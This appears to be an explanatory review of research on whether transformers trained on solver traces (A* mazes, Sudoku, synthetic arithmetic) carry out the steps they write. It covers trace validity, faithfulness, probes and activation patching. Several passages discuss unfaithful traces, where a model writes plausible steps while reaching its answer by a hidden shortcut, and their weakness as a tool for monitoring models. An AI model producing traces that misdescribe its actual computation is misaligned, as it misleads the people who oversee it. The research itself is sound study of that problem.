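# Do models trained on solver traces carry out the steps they write?

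## What a solver trace is, and what it means to follow one

A solver trace is a step-by-step record of a computer program solving a problem by a known procedure. For a maze-solving program, the trace lists the cells the program examined, in order, and the score it calculated for each. Researchers write these records as text and train language models on them, so that a model given a new maze first produces a trace and then a route. Models trained this way often solve more problems than models trained on answers alone. Researchers disagree about why, and in particular about whether such a model performs the computation its written steps describe or reaches the answer some other way.

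The word "trace" alone means any intermediate steps that a model learns to write, or writes, before or while giving its answer, also commonly called a "chain of thought" or "reasoning trace". *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2026) sorts training traces by who or what produced them: people who write out derivations, solvers, or language models whose output is then filtered. Solver traces suit research because the procedure behind them has exact rules, so a program can check every step that a model writes. The drawback is that most of the work uses small networks and artificial tasks.

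### Learning to continue a text

The models are transformers, neural networks that take a sequence of tokens (words, digits or other symbols from a fixed vocabulary) and return a probability for every token that could come next. To train one on solver traces, researchers join each problem, its trace and its answer into one sequence. Training then adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of each token in the trace and the answer, given the tokens before it, and this objective does not refer to search or arithmetic.

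During training, the model always sees the solver's earlier steps, a practice called teacher forcing. When it predicts the fortieth token of a trace, its input is the problem and the solver's first thirty-nine tokens, even if the model would have gone wrong at the fifth on its own. At test time, the model receives only the problem. It picks a token, appends it to its input, and repeats this until the answer is complete. If it writes a wrong step, it must continue from that step, and correct training traces contain no examples of that situation. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, describe the danger as a snowballing of errors.

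There is still good reason to expect written steps to help. A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so the computation available before the next token is the same for an easy problem as for a hard one. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021) argued that a trace loosens this limit because more tokens mean more passes through the network. The paper also argued that the model can look up an earlier result in its own text instead of holding everything in its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer.

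### A* on a three-by-three grid

Many of these experiments use a solver called A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard algorithm for finding a shortest path. It keeps an open list of positions it has found but not yet explored from, and a closed list of positions it has finished with. Each position *n* has two numbers: *g*(*n*), the length of the path from the start so far, and *h*(*n*), an estimate of the distance still to go. On a grid where every move up, down, left or right has length 1, the usual estimate is the horizontal plus vertical distance to the goal, ignoring walls.

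The algorithm repeatedly takes the open position with the smallest *g* + *h*, moves it to the closed list and adds its free neighbors to the open list. When it closes the goal, it follows the links from the goal back to the start and returns the path. Because the estimate never exceeds the true remaining distance, the path is the shortest possible.

*Beyond A** (Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) turns this procedure into text by logging every change to the two lists. A "create" line marks a position that enters the open list, and a "close" line marks one that moves to the closed list. The paper's example is a three-by-three maze with the start at (0, 2), the goal at (1, 0), and a wall at (1, 2), beside the start. Each line gives a cell's two coordinates, then *g* and *h*, both prefixed with "c" for cost.

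| Line in the trace | What the algorithm does | Open list afterwards, with *g* + *h* |
|---|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | adds the start | (0, 2): 3 |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | explores from the start | empty |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | adds the only free neighbor | (0, 1): 3 |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | explores from it | empty |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | adds one neighbor | (0, 0): 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | adds the other | (0, 0): 3 and (1, 1): 3 |
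| close 0 0 c2 c1 | breaks the tie in favor of (0, 0) | (1, 1): 3 |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | finds the goal | (1, 1): 3 and (1, 0): 3 |
| close 1 0 c3 c0 | closes the goal and stops | (1, 1): 3 |

The answer follows the last line as a list of cells: (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0). Twice in this short run, two cells had the same total, and the algorithm needed a rule to choose between them. If that rule is fixed, each maze has exactly one trace, and the earlier tokens determine each next one. A run that closed (1, 1) first would have been an equally valid A* trace if ties were broken at random.

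The line "create 1 2 c1 c2" would be a mistake because it would put a wall on the open list. The line "close 1 0 c3 c0" would be a mistake if it came third, because it would close a cell that the search had not yet found. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that catches such errors. It reads a trace from top to bottom, keeps its own open and closed lists, and flags the first line that it cannot carry out. The program does not list closing cells in the wrong order as an error, so a trace can apparently pass even if it does not always close the lowest-cost open cell next.

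### Useful, valid, faithful

Three properties can make a trace look good, and much of the argument in this field comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

Usefulness is the gain in answer accuracy (the share of problems whose final answer is correct) from training with traces rather than on answers alone. To measure it, researchers train the same network once with traces and once without, then subtract the accuracy of the second, called the answer-only baseline, from that of the first. When Nye and colleagues taught a model to evaluate polynomials, the baseline got 31.8 percent right and the model trained with traces got 50.7 percent, a usefulness of about 19 points. Usefulness can also be negative. When they had only 374 programming tasks for training, their model that traced each program line by line solved 5.1 percent of the test tasks, while the model that predicted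 the output directly solved 10.3 percent. Usefulness therefore describes a whole set of training data and a way of training on it, and a single trace can be called useful only as part of that set.

A trace is valid if a checker can replay it on the given problem without finding an illegal or wrong step. The nine lines in the table are valid for that maze and invalid for almost any other. Validity also depends on what the checker looks at. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, study synthetic school arithmetic, and their checker makes four demands:

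- every name that a step uses must have a definition earlier in the trace;
- each definition must draw on exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes;
- the arithmetic must be right;
- the trace must end by defining the quantity that the problem asks for.

The checker fails a step that reads the wrong quantity, even if that quantity happens to have the right value. But it doesn't check which operation combines two quantities, so a trace can pass and still end in a wrong answer.

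A trace is faithful if it describes the computation that produced the answer. Replaying the text cannot establish this, because it depends on what happened inside the network. Definitions differ somewhat. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on, and notes that a faithful trace may still be incorrect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) is stricter. It requires a correct causal account of the underlying computation and includes sound reasoning among its four criteria, which makes part of validity a condition of faithfulness. Where a program can check validity separately, a definition that leaves validity out is easier to work with.

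A made-up example shows how the three can differ. In the problem, a is 3, b is 4 more than a, and c is twice b, and the task is to find c. The correct chain is a = 3, b = a + 4 = 7, c = 2b = 14.

Suppose a model writes exactly this chain and answers 14, but it has learned in training that the answer to problems of this form is 2a + 8. It computes 14 directly from the problem and writes the line about b only because the training traces always had one. The trace is valid but unfaithful, and no checker that reads only the text could detect this. Sometimes the mismatch is visible, as when the model writes the correct chain and then answers 15. Valmeekam and colleagues found such cases in their maze experiments, where a legal search led to one path and the model gave another. Their program counts these as invalid traces, which affects what their percentages mean.

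Suppose the model writes a = 3, b = a + 4 = 8, c = 2b = 14, and answers 14. The checker stops at the second step because 3 + 4 is not 8. The third step is also wrong, since twice 8 is not 14. If training on traces still made this model more accurate than its answer-only baseline, then the traces are useful even though this one is invalid.

For a trace to have all three properties, the model must add 4 to 3, write 7, read that 7 back at the next step, double it and answer 14. Training on traces must also have raised the model's accuracy. Most readers picture this when they see a worked solution. A trace can also be faithful but wrong, as when a model miscalculates b as 8, writes 8, doubles it and answers 16.

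Puduppully and colleagues argue that a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid derivation, and that an invalid trace does not show that the network did no useful reasoning internally. Their experiments measure validity, not faithfulness. Still, an invalid trace before a correct answer is some evidence that the model did not carry out the steps as written. Carrying out the steps "b = 8, c = 2b" would not give 14, so at least one of them misdescribes what happened. This evidence is weaker for a long search, where the error may be in an abandoned branch that did not affect the answer.

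### Why the answer need not depend on the steps

An answer written after a series of steps does not necessarily depend on them. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between two paths to the answer, one that goes from the prompt through the trace and a shortcut that goes directly from the prompt. Both are available to a transformer, because when it produces the first token of the answer, it can draw on every earlier token, including the problem statement.

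Training does not prevent the network from taking the shortcut. In a correct training example, 14 follows both from the written b = 7 and from the problem itself, and the objective rewards a high probability for 14 however the network computes it. The network therefore learns whichever method is easier. It probably takes the shortcut on short problems, which it can solve in a single pass through the layers, and relies more on the written steps when one pass is not enough.

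Findings from general-purpose language models fit that expectation, at least loosely. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Emmons and colleagues in which traces tended to be faithful when the model could not perform well without them, and work by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer.

A trace can be unfaithful even if the answer depends on part of it. A model might compute 14 from the problem, write it in the last line as the value of c, and copy that value into the answer. Changing the written 14 would then change the answer, even though the model never used the line about b. Editing one written step can therefore show whether the model uses that step, but not necessarily whether it uses the steps around it.

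### Looking past the text

The text alone cannot establish faithfulness, so some researchers examine the network's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a quantity from these activations. In the example, researchers might use a probe to predict the value of b from the activations at the end of the problem, before the model has written anything. If the probe predicts 7, the activations already contain the value, though the network may not be using it.

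Activation patching tests whether a model uses a particular part of its internal state to produce its answer. The experimenter runs the model on the problem with a = 3 and again with a = 5, copies that part of the state from the second run into the first, and checks whether the answer moves from 14 towards 18.

The choice of test problems provides another kind of evidence. An in-distribution test uses new problems of the same kind as the training problems, while an out-of-distribution test uses problems unlike them, for example longer, deeper or generated by another method. Puduppully and colleagues train on problems that need at most 15 operations and test on problems that need 20 to 23. A model that has learned the procedure should do better on the longer problems than one that has learned shortcuts for the short ones.

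Many models also go through reinforcement learning after learning to imitate traces. The model produces its own outputs, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each output receives a reward. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and assigns the result to every token in that output.

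In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its R1-Zero model with 16 outputs per question and a reward for a correct answer in the prescribed format, with no constraint on the reasoning before the answer. Outcome-only reinforcement learning of this sort gives a false step in a successful output the same credit as a true one. If 4 of the 16 outputs are correct and get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each token of a correct output about +1.73 and each token of a wrong one about −0.58.

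### From scratchpads to search traces

The best-known early example of training on written-out computation is from 2021, when Nye and colleagues gave models a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model wrote that 9 plus 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 plus 5 plus 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. They trained the models on numbers of up to eight digits. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while accuracy with a scratchpad improved steadily as the models got larger.

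To test whether the gain came only from the extra information in the training data, the team took a model that had learned with scratchpads and trained it to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, so the tokens written at test time evidently contributed to the gain.

The same study also had a model with 137 billion parameters (adjustable weights) trace short Python programs line by line, and compared both the final output and the whole trace with a real execution. On individual test examples, the best model got 46.0 percent of outputs right and matched the full trace in 41.9 percent. The paper rightly treated the high rate of exact traces as promising, but at least about one in eleven correct outputs followed a trace that differed from the real execution.

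Two studies in 2024 moved from fixed calculations to search, which involves dead ends and reversals. Lehnert and colleagues, at Meta, trained networks from scratch on A* traces for mazes and for Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares. When training data were scarce, their smallest network trained on traces, with 15 million parameters, beat a 175-million-parameter network trained only on answers at solving mazes. Where A* broke ties by a fixed rule, they checked whether the entire output matched the solver's token for token. It did for more than 90 percent of test mazes, over thousands of tokens. Errors did not build up along the output, though teacher forcing might have led one to expect that. Where A* broke ties at random, they sampled 64 outputs per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them contained an optimal plan, regardless of the trace.

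For each Sokoban training puzzle, they then sampled 32 outputs from the network, took the shortest one that ended in an optimal plan, and trained the network further on it if it was shorter than the original A* sequence. After three rounds, the resulting model, Searchformer, solved 93.7 percent of test puzzles optimally, with traces on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A*. Because they selected outputs only by length and final plan, the shortened traces may not have been legal searches.

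Gandhi and colleagues used Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 74, 24, 36 and 44 can make 18, since (74 + 24) − (36 + 44) = 18. The researchers trained a network of 250 million parameters on 500,000 search records from twelve simple strategies. Only about 57 percent of these records reached the target. The network solved 51.27 percent of new problems, while a network trained only on the optimal steps solved 25.73 percent. The second network also wrote steps, so the gap measures the benefit of showing the search, not usefulness in the strict sense.

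An output counted as correct if a correct path appeared anywhere in it. The team also found an average of about 2.2 arithmetic errors per output, but that average covers all outputs, so we can't tell from it how many of the solved problems came with a faulty search.

Valmeekam and colleagues later wrote that such studies had not analyzed whether the traces their models generated were correct. This slightly overstates the gap, given the exact-match scores and error counts. But neither study had reported how often a correct answer follows an invalid trace, which is the figure that bears on whether a model carries out its steps. Valmeekam and colleagues ran their checker on the maze networks that Lehnert's team had trained and found a significant number of correct plans after invalid traces at every size, from 15 million to 175 million parameters.

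## The view that models learn the solver's procedure

When a small network reproduces an A* search token for token on most new mazes, as the networks of Lehnert and colleagues did, the obvious explanation is that it has learned to run A*. The case for that explanation can be laid out in four steps:

1. The problem and the earlier steps determine each step of a solver trace.
2. If training covers enough varied problems, a network predicts the next step better by computing it than by recalling similar examples.
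3. At test time, the network continues from the steps it has written.
4. So a network that solves new problems in this way is executing the solver's procedure.

The three premises are fairly well supported. The conclusion needs evidence from inside the network, which now exists for one kind of Sudoku step.

### How well the premises hold

The earlier text fully determines the next step when A* breaks ties by a fixed rule, but other solvers can have several valid next steps. In Sudoku, the player fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, every column and every three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once, and several cells are often ready to fill at once. If the solver picks among them at random, the earlier text determines which moves are valid but not which one comes next, so a network can at best spread its probability over all of them. *Teaching Transformers to Solve Combinatorial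 Problems through Efficient Trial & Error* (Giannoulis, Pantis and Tzamos, 2025) builds this into the training objective. The usual objective rewards only the token that the solver happened to write. The paper's objective instead minimizes the sum of −log *p* over every valid next move, which is lowest when all those moves get equal probability. This helped the network learn the basic rules from less training text.

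A bigger gap is that traces leave out some of the solver's work. Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, recorded a Sudoku solver with seven strategies. Two fill a cell, and the other five only rule out digits. The traces list only filled cells, so they omit the steps of those five strategies. The network has to do any such elimination between one token and the next.

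Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used synthetic arithmetic problems in which each trace computes only the quantities the question requires. The trace does not show how to identify those quantities, so the network must do this within its fixed number of layers. They found that the number of layers mattered a great deal, with a 16-layer network solving longer problems than a 4-layer network with twice as many parameters.

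Recall of training examples is easy to rule out. Ye and colleagues reduced each solution to a template by removing its numbers and names. They estimated that the longest problems in their harder training set had more than 90 trillion templates, far too many for their standard network of roughly 100 million parameters to store. They also kept the templates of the test problems out of training. Giannoulis and colleagues drew each training puzzle at random from all 6.7 × 10²¹ completed Sudoku grids, so their network in effect never saw the same puzzle twice.

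But a network that does not memorize does not necessarily follow the solver's procedure. It could learn rules of thumb that predict the solver's next step on nearly every familiar problem but fail on unfamiliar ones. Testing on problems longer than those in training helps distinguish these possibilities. Ye and colleagues trained a 12-layer network on problems of up to 15 operations and counted a solution as correct only if every step was valid. The network scored 99.3 percent at 15 operations, 92.0 percent at 20 and 77.9 percent at 23.

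The network had never seen a problem of that length, so it could not have produced those scores from memorized templates. The scores also do not look like the result of an exact procedure with an occasional slip. If each operation failed independently at the rate implied by the 15-operation score, the network would still have solved about 98.9 percent of the 23-operation problems. The individual steps must have become less reliable as the problems got longer.

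The premise that the network continues from its own steps is true because of how transformers generate text, but the network could still ignore those steps or go astray after a mistake. Shah and colleagues trained their network on traces with no wrong digits and found that once it made an error, further errors became more likely. Giannoulis and colleagues included wrong guesses in their training data. When their solver runs out of simple deductions, it guesses a digit and continues until it finishes or hits a contradiction. If it hits a contradiction, it goes back and tries another digit. Their network was therefore trained on examples of recovering from a legal guess that turned out wrong, but not from an illegal step.

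Even with all of this granted, the conclusion does not follow, because quite different internal computations can produce the same tokens.

### One deduction, layer by layer

Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026), in *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, have made the most detailed study of what a network trained on solver traces computes internally. They trained an 8-layer transformer on traces of 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, one per puzzle. Each token places a digit in a cell, except a few that mark the end of the clues, the start of a guess, a failed guess and success. The solver first fills all cells that have only one possible digit. When none is left, it looks for digits that have only one possible place in a row, column or box. When that fails too, it guesses in a cell with the fewest possible digits. The solver picks at random among equivalent options, so the network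 could not rely on a fixed order. The network solved 97.5 percent of 150,000 new grids.

Suppose the cell in row 5, column 5 is empty. Row 5 contains 1, 4 and 8, column 5 contains 2, 6 and 9, and the central box contains 3 and 7. A candidate for a cell is a digit that does not yet appear in its row, column or box. Here the only candidate is 5. A cell with only one candidate is called a "naked single", and the solver would write "R5C5=5".

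Kniazev and Fijalkow trained 243 probes on the network's activations at the end of the clues to see what it computes before it writes anything. Each probe predicts whether a particular one of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains a particular one of the nine digits, such as whether row 5 contains a 4. From layer 4 onwards, these probes were right essentially every time. Probes for the digit in each cell reached only about 80 percent accuracy.

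A third set of probes, for the candidates of each cell, was also perfect in layers 4 to 6. Each probe corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Probes for the same digit in two cells had a similarity of about 0.33 if the cells shared only a row, column or box, and about 0.65 if they shared both a box and a row or column. These values are close to the one third and two thirds that would be expected if each cell's direction were the sum of three independent directions of equal length, one each for its row, column and box. The network evidently keeps a table of which digits each row, column and box contains, and gets the candidates from that.

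The middle layers also contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Kniazev and Fijalkow found heads that concentrate on particular regions of the grid and lower the scores of digits already present there. One head in layer 4 covers columns 4 to 6, so in the example it should lower the scores for putting 2, 6 or 9 in column 5. Another in layer 6 covers the central box and should lower the scores for 3 and 7. When they replaced each head's output with its average, the scores of illegal placements in its region rose by 1.43 for the layer 4 head and 0.94 for the layer 6 head, while scores in a comparable region elsewhere fell slightly.

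By the last stage of the network, the right digit was ahead of the other eight for its cell in 98.77 percent of about 1.07 million naked singles. In the example, 5 is now ahead for row 5, column 5. Then 91 neurons in the final layer determine which cell the network fills. Each responds strongly when one particular cell has exactly one candidate, and together they cover all 81 cells. The neuron for row 5, column 5 raises the scores of all nine digits in that cell by nearly the same amount. Because 5 is already ahead, most of the added probability goes to "R5C5=5" when the network converts its scores into probabilities.

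Kniazev and Fijalkow tested these neurons on 1,000 boards that had two naked singles each. They took the neuron for the cell that the network was about to fill and replaced its output with its average output. The probability of that placement fell by 0.59, while the score of the placement in the other cell rose slightly. The test is convincing because the second cell serves as a control on the same board.

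Once the network has written "R5C5=5", 5 should count as present in row 5, column 5 and the central box, which may leave another cell with only one candidate. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested whether the network updates its table by applying their original probes later in the trace. The probes' cut-off between "present" and "absent" no longer worked well on the fuller board, but the probes from layers 4 to 7 still ranked present digits above absent ones almost perfectly. The network therefore updates the table with the steps it has written.

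### Does the network use the table?

Successful probes do not show that the network uses the table, so Kniazev and Fijalkow used activation patching. They paired each of 300 boards, taken at the end of the clues, with the same board one placement later. In the example, the pair is the board before and after 5 goes into row 5, column 5.

Call the activations for the two boards *x*₁ and *x*₂. Three probe directions matter here, those for a 5 in row 5, in column 5 and in the central box. For each direction *w*, scaled to length 1, Kniazev and Fijalkow moved the first board's activations to match the second along that direction only:

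*x*₁ + Σ (*w* · *x*₂ − *w* · *x*₁) *w*

The text still showed an empty cell, but the activations now marked 5 as already taken. Making this change at layer 4 lowered the score of the original placement by almost 25 on average, from 16.8 to about −8. The network's top prediction changed in 99 percent of cases, and about three quarters of the new predictions were legal placements on the original board.

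The 99 percent figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The boards in the analysis had about two naked singles on average, and training on a random order does little to favor one over the other, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the network's first choice. The same edit changed the top prediction in 95 to 99 percent of cases even at the earliest points tested, before the table had formed.

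The size of the drop is more informative. It was at most 15 at those early points and between 19 and 25 later. Kniazev and Fijalkow acknowledge that they relied on a single patching method, and a comparison with equally large changes in random directions would strengthen the result. Together with the tests on heads and neurons, the result is still good evidence that the network finds naked singles from its table of rows, columns and boxes.

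The network applies the solver's rule, which is to fill a cell when only one digit remains possible, and it does so from a table that contains exactly the information the rule needs. But it has not learned the solver's way of storing and scanning the board. It doesn't work with a list of candidates for each cell, as the solver does, and it evaluates all 81 cells at once. How much these differences count against the view that it learned the solver's procedure depends on what one means by a procedure. They don't make the trace false, because the trace records only the placement.

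Two years earlier, Shah and colleagues had found signs of candidate sets in a network whose training data did not list candidates. They gave the network a partly filled board and the coordinates of an empty cell, sometimes one it would not have chosen itself. If the solver had three candidates left for that cell, for example, they compared those with the network's three highest-scoring digits. The average overlap was 93.2 percent on boards with 35 filled cells and 99.4 percent on boards with 75.

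Although their abstract describes this as linear probing, they read the network's output scores directly and trained no probe. They also took the number of candidates from the solver and used only puzzles that the network went on to solve. Avoiding digits already in the cell's row, column or box would account for part of the overlap. It is therefore hard to tell how much the network learned of the five strategies that never appear in its traces. Those strategies can rule out a digit that is absent from the row, column and box, which a table like the one in Kniazev and Fijalkow's network could not do on its own.

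The network filled 94.2 percent of cells correctly when it chose which cell to fill next, and 99.0 percent when the solver chose for it. It was good at working out a digit once it had a suitable cell, and most of its errors came from choosing a cell too early.

### Beyond the naked single

The circuit that Kniazev and Fijalkow identified covers only the rule for naked singles. Their solver also places a digit that fits only one cell of a row, even if that cell has other candidates. To do the same, a network has to compare cells. To undo a failed guess, it has to detect a contradiction and reconstruct the board from before the guess. Nobody has yet found the neurons or heads that do either of these things. A network could in principle find naked singles as the solver does and handle guesses by some cruder method.

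There is good evidence that networks can at least produce the right behavior. The network that Giannoulis and colleagues trained on guesses and retreats solved 98.9 percent of 100,000 random puzzles. They report a comparable figure of about 67 percent for Shah and colleagues' network, which could not guess. However, they took the last digit written for each cell as the answer, so the score measures whether the final grid was correct, not whether each guess and retreat was valid.

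Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, did check the steps. In work from November 2026, they trained a model with 360 million parameters on Sudoku traces from five strategies, and every training puzzle came with all five traces:

- repeated sweeps across the grid for naked singles;
- a search for digits with only one possible place in a row, column or box;
- a pass through the digits in order, looking for the one place each can take in a box;
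- a queue of forced cells, where each placement can add new ones;
- backtracking, which tries the digits in ascending order in the first empty cell.

The backtracking traces mark every digit that clashes with the board and every cell that the solver empties again. A program checked whether the model's outputs followed the requested strategy's notation, whether the placements were legal and led to the solution, and whether every deduction was correct. The model scored close to 100 percent on each. The puzzles were easy, since Rahmani and colleagues kept only those that all five strategies could solve, including simple sweeps for naked singles. But a valid backtracking trace must include the wrong placements that the solver would try, so a model could not produce one from the solution alone.

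The model in this experiment doesn't run its layers in a fixed order, as an ordinary transformer does. It has a router, a small component that picks the next layer for each stretch of text. During training, only the router could see the label that named the strategy. At test time, Rahmani and colleagues removed the label and forced the model through the sequence of layers typical of one strategy, and it followed that strategy almost every time. They repeated this with five maze-solving algorithms, again with nearly perfect results. These algorithms share one notation and differ only in the order in which they visit cells, so the sequence of layers must control the order of the search and not just the format.

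The label could reach the rest of the network only through the choice of layers, so training was almost certain to link layers with strategies. That link is therefore weak evidence that each strategy is a separate program inside the model. What happens within those layers is still unknown, and a standard transformer has no router to choose its layers. The near-perfect traces are more relevant here, and they are evidence about the model's behavior.

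### A plan behind the arithmetic

Sudoku is also a favorable case because the placements in Kniazev and Fijalkow's format are the solution, so the network has no separate answer to reach by a shortcut. In arithmetic, the answer comes after the steps, and the network might compute it without using them.

Ye and colleagues drew strong conclusions from their arithmetic models, partly because the models succeeded on longer problems and partly because their solutions were short. In their small example, X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the question is about Y. A solver that computed everything would also work out E. The models almost never took such unnecessary steps, even on problems longer than any in training, and Ye and colleagues inferred that a model plans its solution before it starts writing. But the training solutions never contained unnecessary steps either, and Puduppully and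 colleagues later found that the shortness depends heavily on that feature of the training data and on which quantity the question is about.

To look for the plan itself, Ye and colleagues trained six kinds of probe. In the example, these would try to tell:

- whether the question requires E;
- whether E depends on X;
- whether the trace has already computed X;
- what value X has;
- whether the network could compute Y next;
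- whether Y is both ready to compute and required.

Each probe consists of a linear classifier and a small trainable adjustment to the network's input, which the experimenters use to specify the quantity they want to read out. Because the adjustment might itself contribute to the probe's accuracy, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights and got much lower accuracy. This control shows that the trained weights matter, but the probe could still be combining information that the network itself never combines.

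At the end of the question, before the network had written any of the solution, the probe for required quantities was right 99.8 percent of the time on problems with 15 operations and 94.7 percent on problems with 23. The probe for dependencies was about 99 percent accurate even before the question appeared, and it worked for quantities that the solution would never mention. If the network uses this information, its trace leaves out much of its work. The network would first work out how all the quantities in the problem depend on one another, but the trace shows only the calculation of those needed for the answer.

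The best evidence that the network uses the information the probe detects comes from the network's mistakes. Ye and colleagues changed existing problems to ask about a different quantity, which led the networks to write a few unnecessary steps. On these problems, the probe classified roughly 90 percent or more of quantities correctly. But among the quantities that a network computed needlessly, the probe had wrongly classified between 51 and 84 percent as required, depending on the test set. Networks also often went wrong by trying to compute a quantity too early, and in a large share of these cases the probe had wrongly classified that quantity as ready to compute.

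So the probes predict a network's errors as well as its correct answers, which means they are probably reading something relevant. The evidence is still correlational, because Ye and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether the solution changed with them. Kniazev and Fijalkow did this for Sudoku.

Their probes also could not have detected a shortcut to the answer. They trained the value probe to return "not yet known" for every quantity that the trace had not reached. If a network had already worked out the final answer from the problem alone, this training would have made the probe ignore it.

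## The view that models copy the form of the trace and find the answer another way

A model trained to write traces would still write one even if it had already worked out the answer. Subbarao Kambhampati and his research group at Arizona State University have argued for this possibility more than anyone else. They think a model trained on traces learns what traces look like, and that its answers improve for some reason other than the meaning of the steps.

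### The argument against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati and colleagues set out this position at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. It covers the raw tokens a model writes before its answer, but not the tidied summaries some companies show users or calls to outside tools, which the tools must be able to interpret. They accept that writing these tokens makes models more accurate. They ask whether the problem and the trace together lead to the answer by a logic a reader could follow, or whether the trace merely changes the probabilities of the tokens that come next.

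Kambhampati and colleagues argue partly from how models learn, since neither imitation nor outcome-only reinforcement learning requires the written steps to describe what the network computes. A model trained on people's scratch work will produce text that resembles scratch work, whatever happens inside it. DeepSeek's researchers had highlighted an "aha" in their model's output, as if the model had suddenly realized something. Kambhampati and colleagues object that a person's "aha" can mark a change of mental state, whereas the model has no such state and starts its next pass with the same text plus one token.

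That objection is too strong. A transformer carries forward no information that it could not recompute from the text, but it can compute a lot from the text. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku network, for example, computed a table of the board. Activations could in principle also represent a change of approach, so probes could test whether an "aha" accompanies such a change.

In an experiment by the same group, people who saw a model's trace, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept the model's answer even when it was wrong. The group therefore recommends checking answers with an independent program and advises against relying on traces to monitor models where safety is critical.

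Their central claim is weaker than their paper's title suggests. They accept that a trace can have a meaning people understand, but say that it doesn't need one and that any such meaning may be a coincidence inherited from the training data. One faithful trace would not refute this, but evidence that written steps reliably correspond to internal computations would count against it. They consider the existing evidence for such a correspondence circumstantial. The Sudoku circuit is the kind of evidence they ask for, but it covers only one rule in one small network.

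As for what the tokens do instead, the group offers a conjecture that it calls speculative. A trace may be an addition that the model makes to its own prompt. Let *T* be the problem and *PA* the added text (for "prompt augmentation"). LLM(*x*) is what the model writes after *x*, and Sol(*y*, *T*) means that *y* solves *T*. The addition helps if

P(Sol(LLM(*T* + *PA*), *T*)) > P(Sol(LLM(*T*), *T*))

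Training would then teach the model a function that maps each problem to a helpful addition. An addition can satisfy the inequality whether or not it makes sense to people. A correct A* trace would satisfy it simply because a path is easier to find from a finished search than from the maze alone. The inequality only restates that traces are useful, without explaining why.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Kambhampati describes the process as "approximate retrieval", somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning. On this account, the intermediate tokens work like words that someone mumbles to jog their memory, and it hardly matters which words they are. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI disagrees in the same article, saying that his company's model reasons as a human would. The researchers interviewed agreed that failures found in small open models may not carry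 over to the newest commercial ones. This caution applies even more to failures found in networks trained only on mazes.

### The mazes and the checker

Valmeekam and colleagues draw their main evidence from networks they trained on A* traces. They used the design of Qwen2.5, a small language model, but cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters, and started from random weights. They trained each network on 500,000 mazes on a 30-by-30 grid, each with an A* trace and a path, and tested each one on 1,000 new mazes of each of five types. Any legal path to the goal counted as correct, even if not the shortest.

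Three of the five maze types have no loops, so exactly one path leads from start to goal without doubling back. Wilson's algorithm builds such mazes from random walks and makes every layout equally likely. Kruskal's algorithm removes walls at random and tends to leave short dead ends, while randomized depth-first search makes long corridors. The other two types have loops. The "drunkard's walk" algorithm digs out a cave by moving at random, and in the Searchformer-style mazes of Lehnert and colleagues, 30 to 50 percent of the cells are walls. Valmeekam and colleagues trained one network on Wilson mazes and another on Searchformer-style mazes.

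Their checker can report seven kinds of error. An example problem comes from *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same group. The start is at (18, 11), the goal is at (15, 12), and the cells around them are all free. The 25-line A* trace begins by closing the start and ends by closing the goal. The resulting path is (18, 11), (17, 11), (16, 11), (15, 11), (15, 12).

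The table gives an example of each error in this maze. It also shows how often each was the first error in the two networks' outputs, across all five test sets. The checker stops at the first error because one illegal step can make many later ones illegal.

| First error | Example | Wilson network | Searchformer-style network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The line is malformed | "create 17 c1 c3", with a coordinate missing | 35.8% | 31.1% |
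| The step closes a cell that is not on the open list | "close 15 12" as the second line | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| The answer differs from the path that the search found | a path through (18, 12) | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| The step refers to a wall | "create 0 11", part of the outer wall | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| The search never closes the goal | the trace stops one line early | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| The step returns to a closed cell | "create 18 11" later in the trace | under 0.1% | 0.2% |
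| The new cell is not next to the one just closed | "create 16 11" as the second line | 0% | 0.1% |
| No error | | 42.6% | 39.7% |

More than a third of the Wilson network's traces contain a malformed line. The network solved none of the looped mazes, which made up two fifths of the test, so most of the malformed traces probably come from those mazes.

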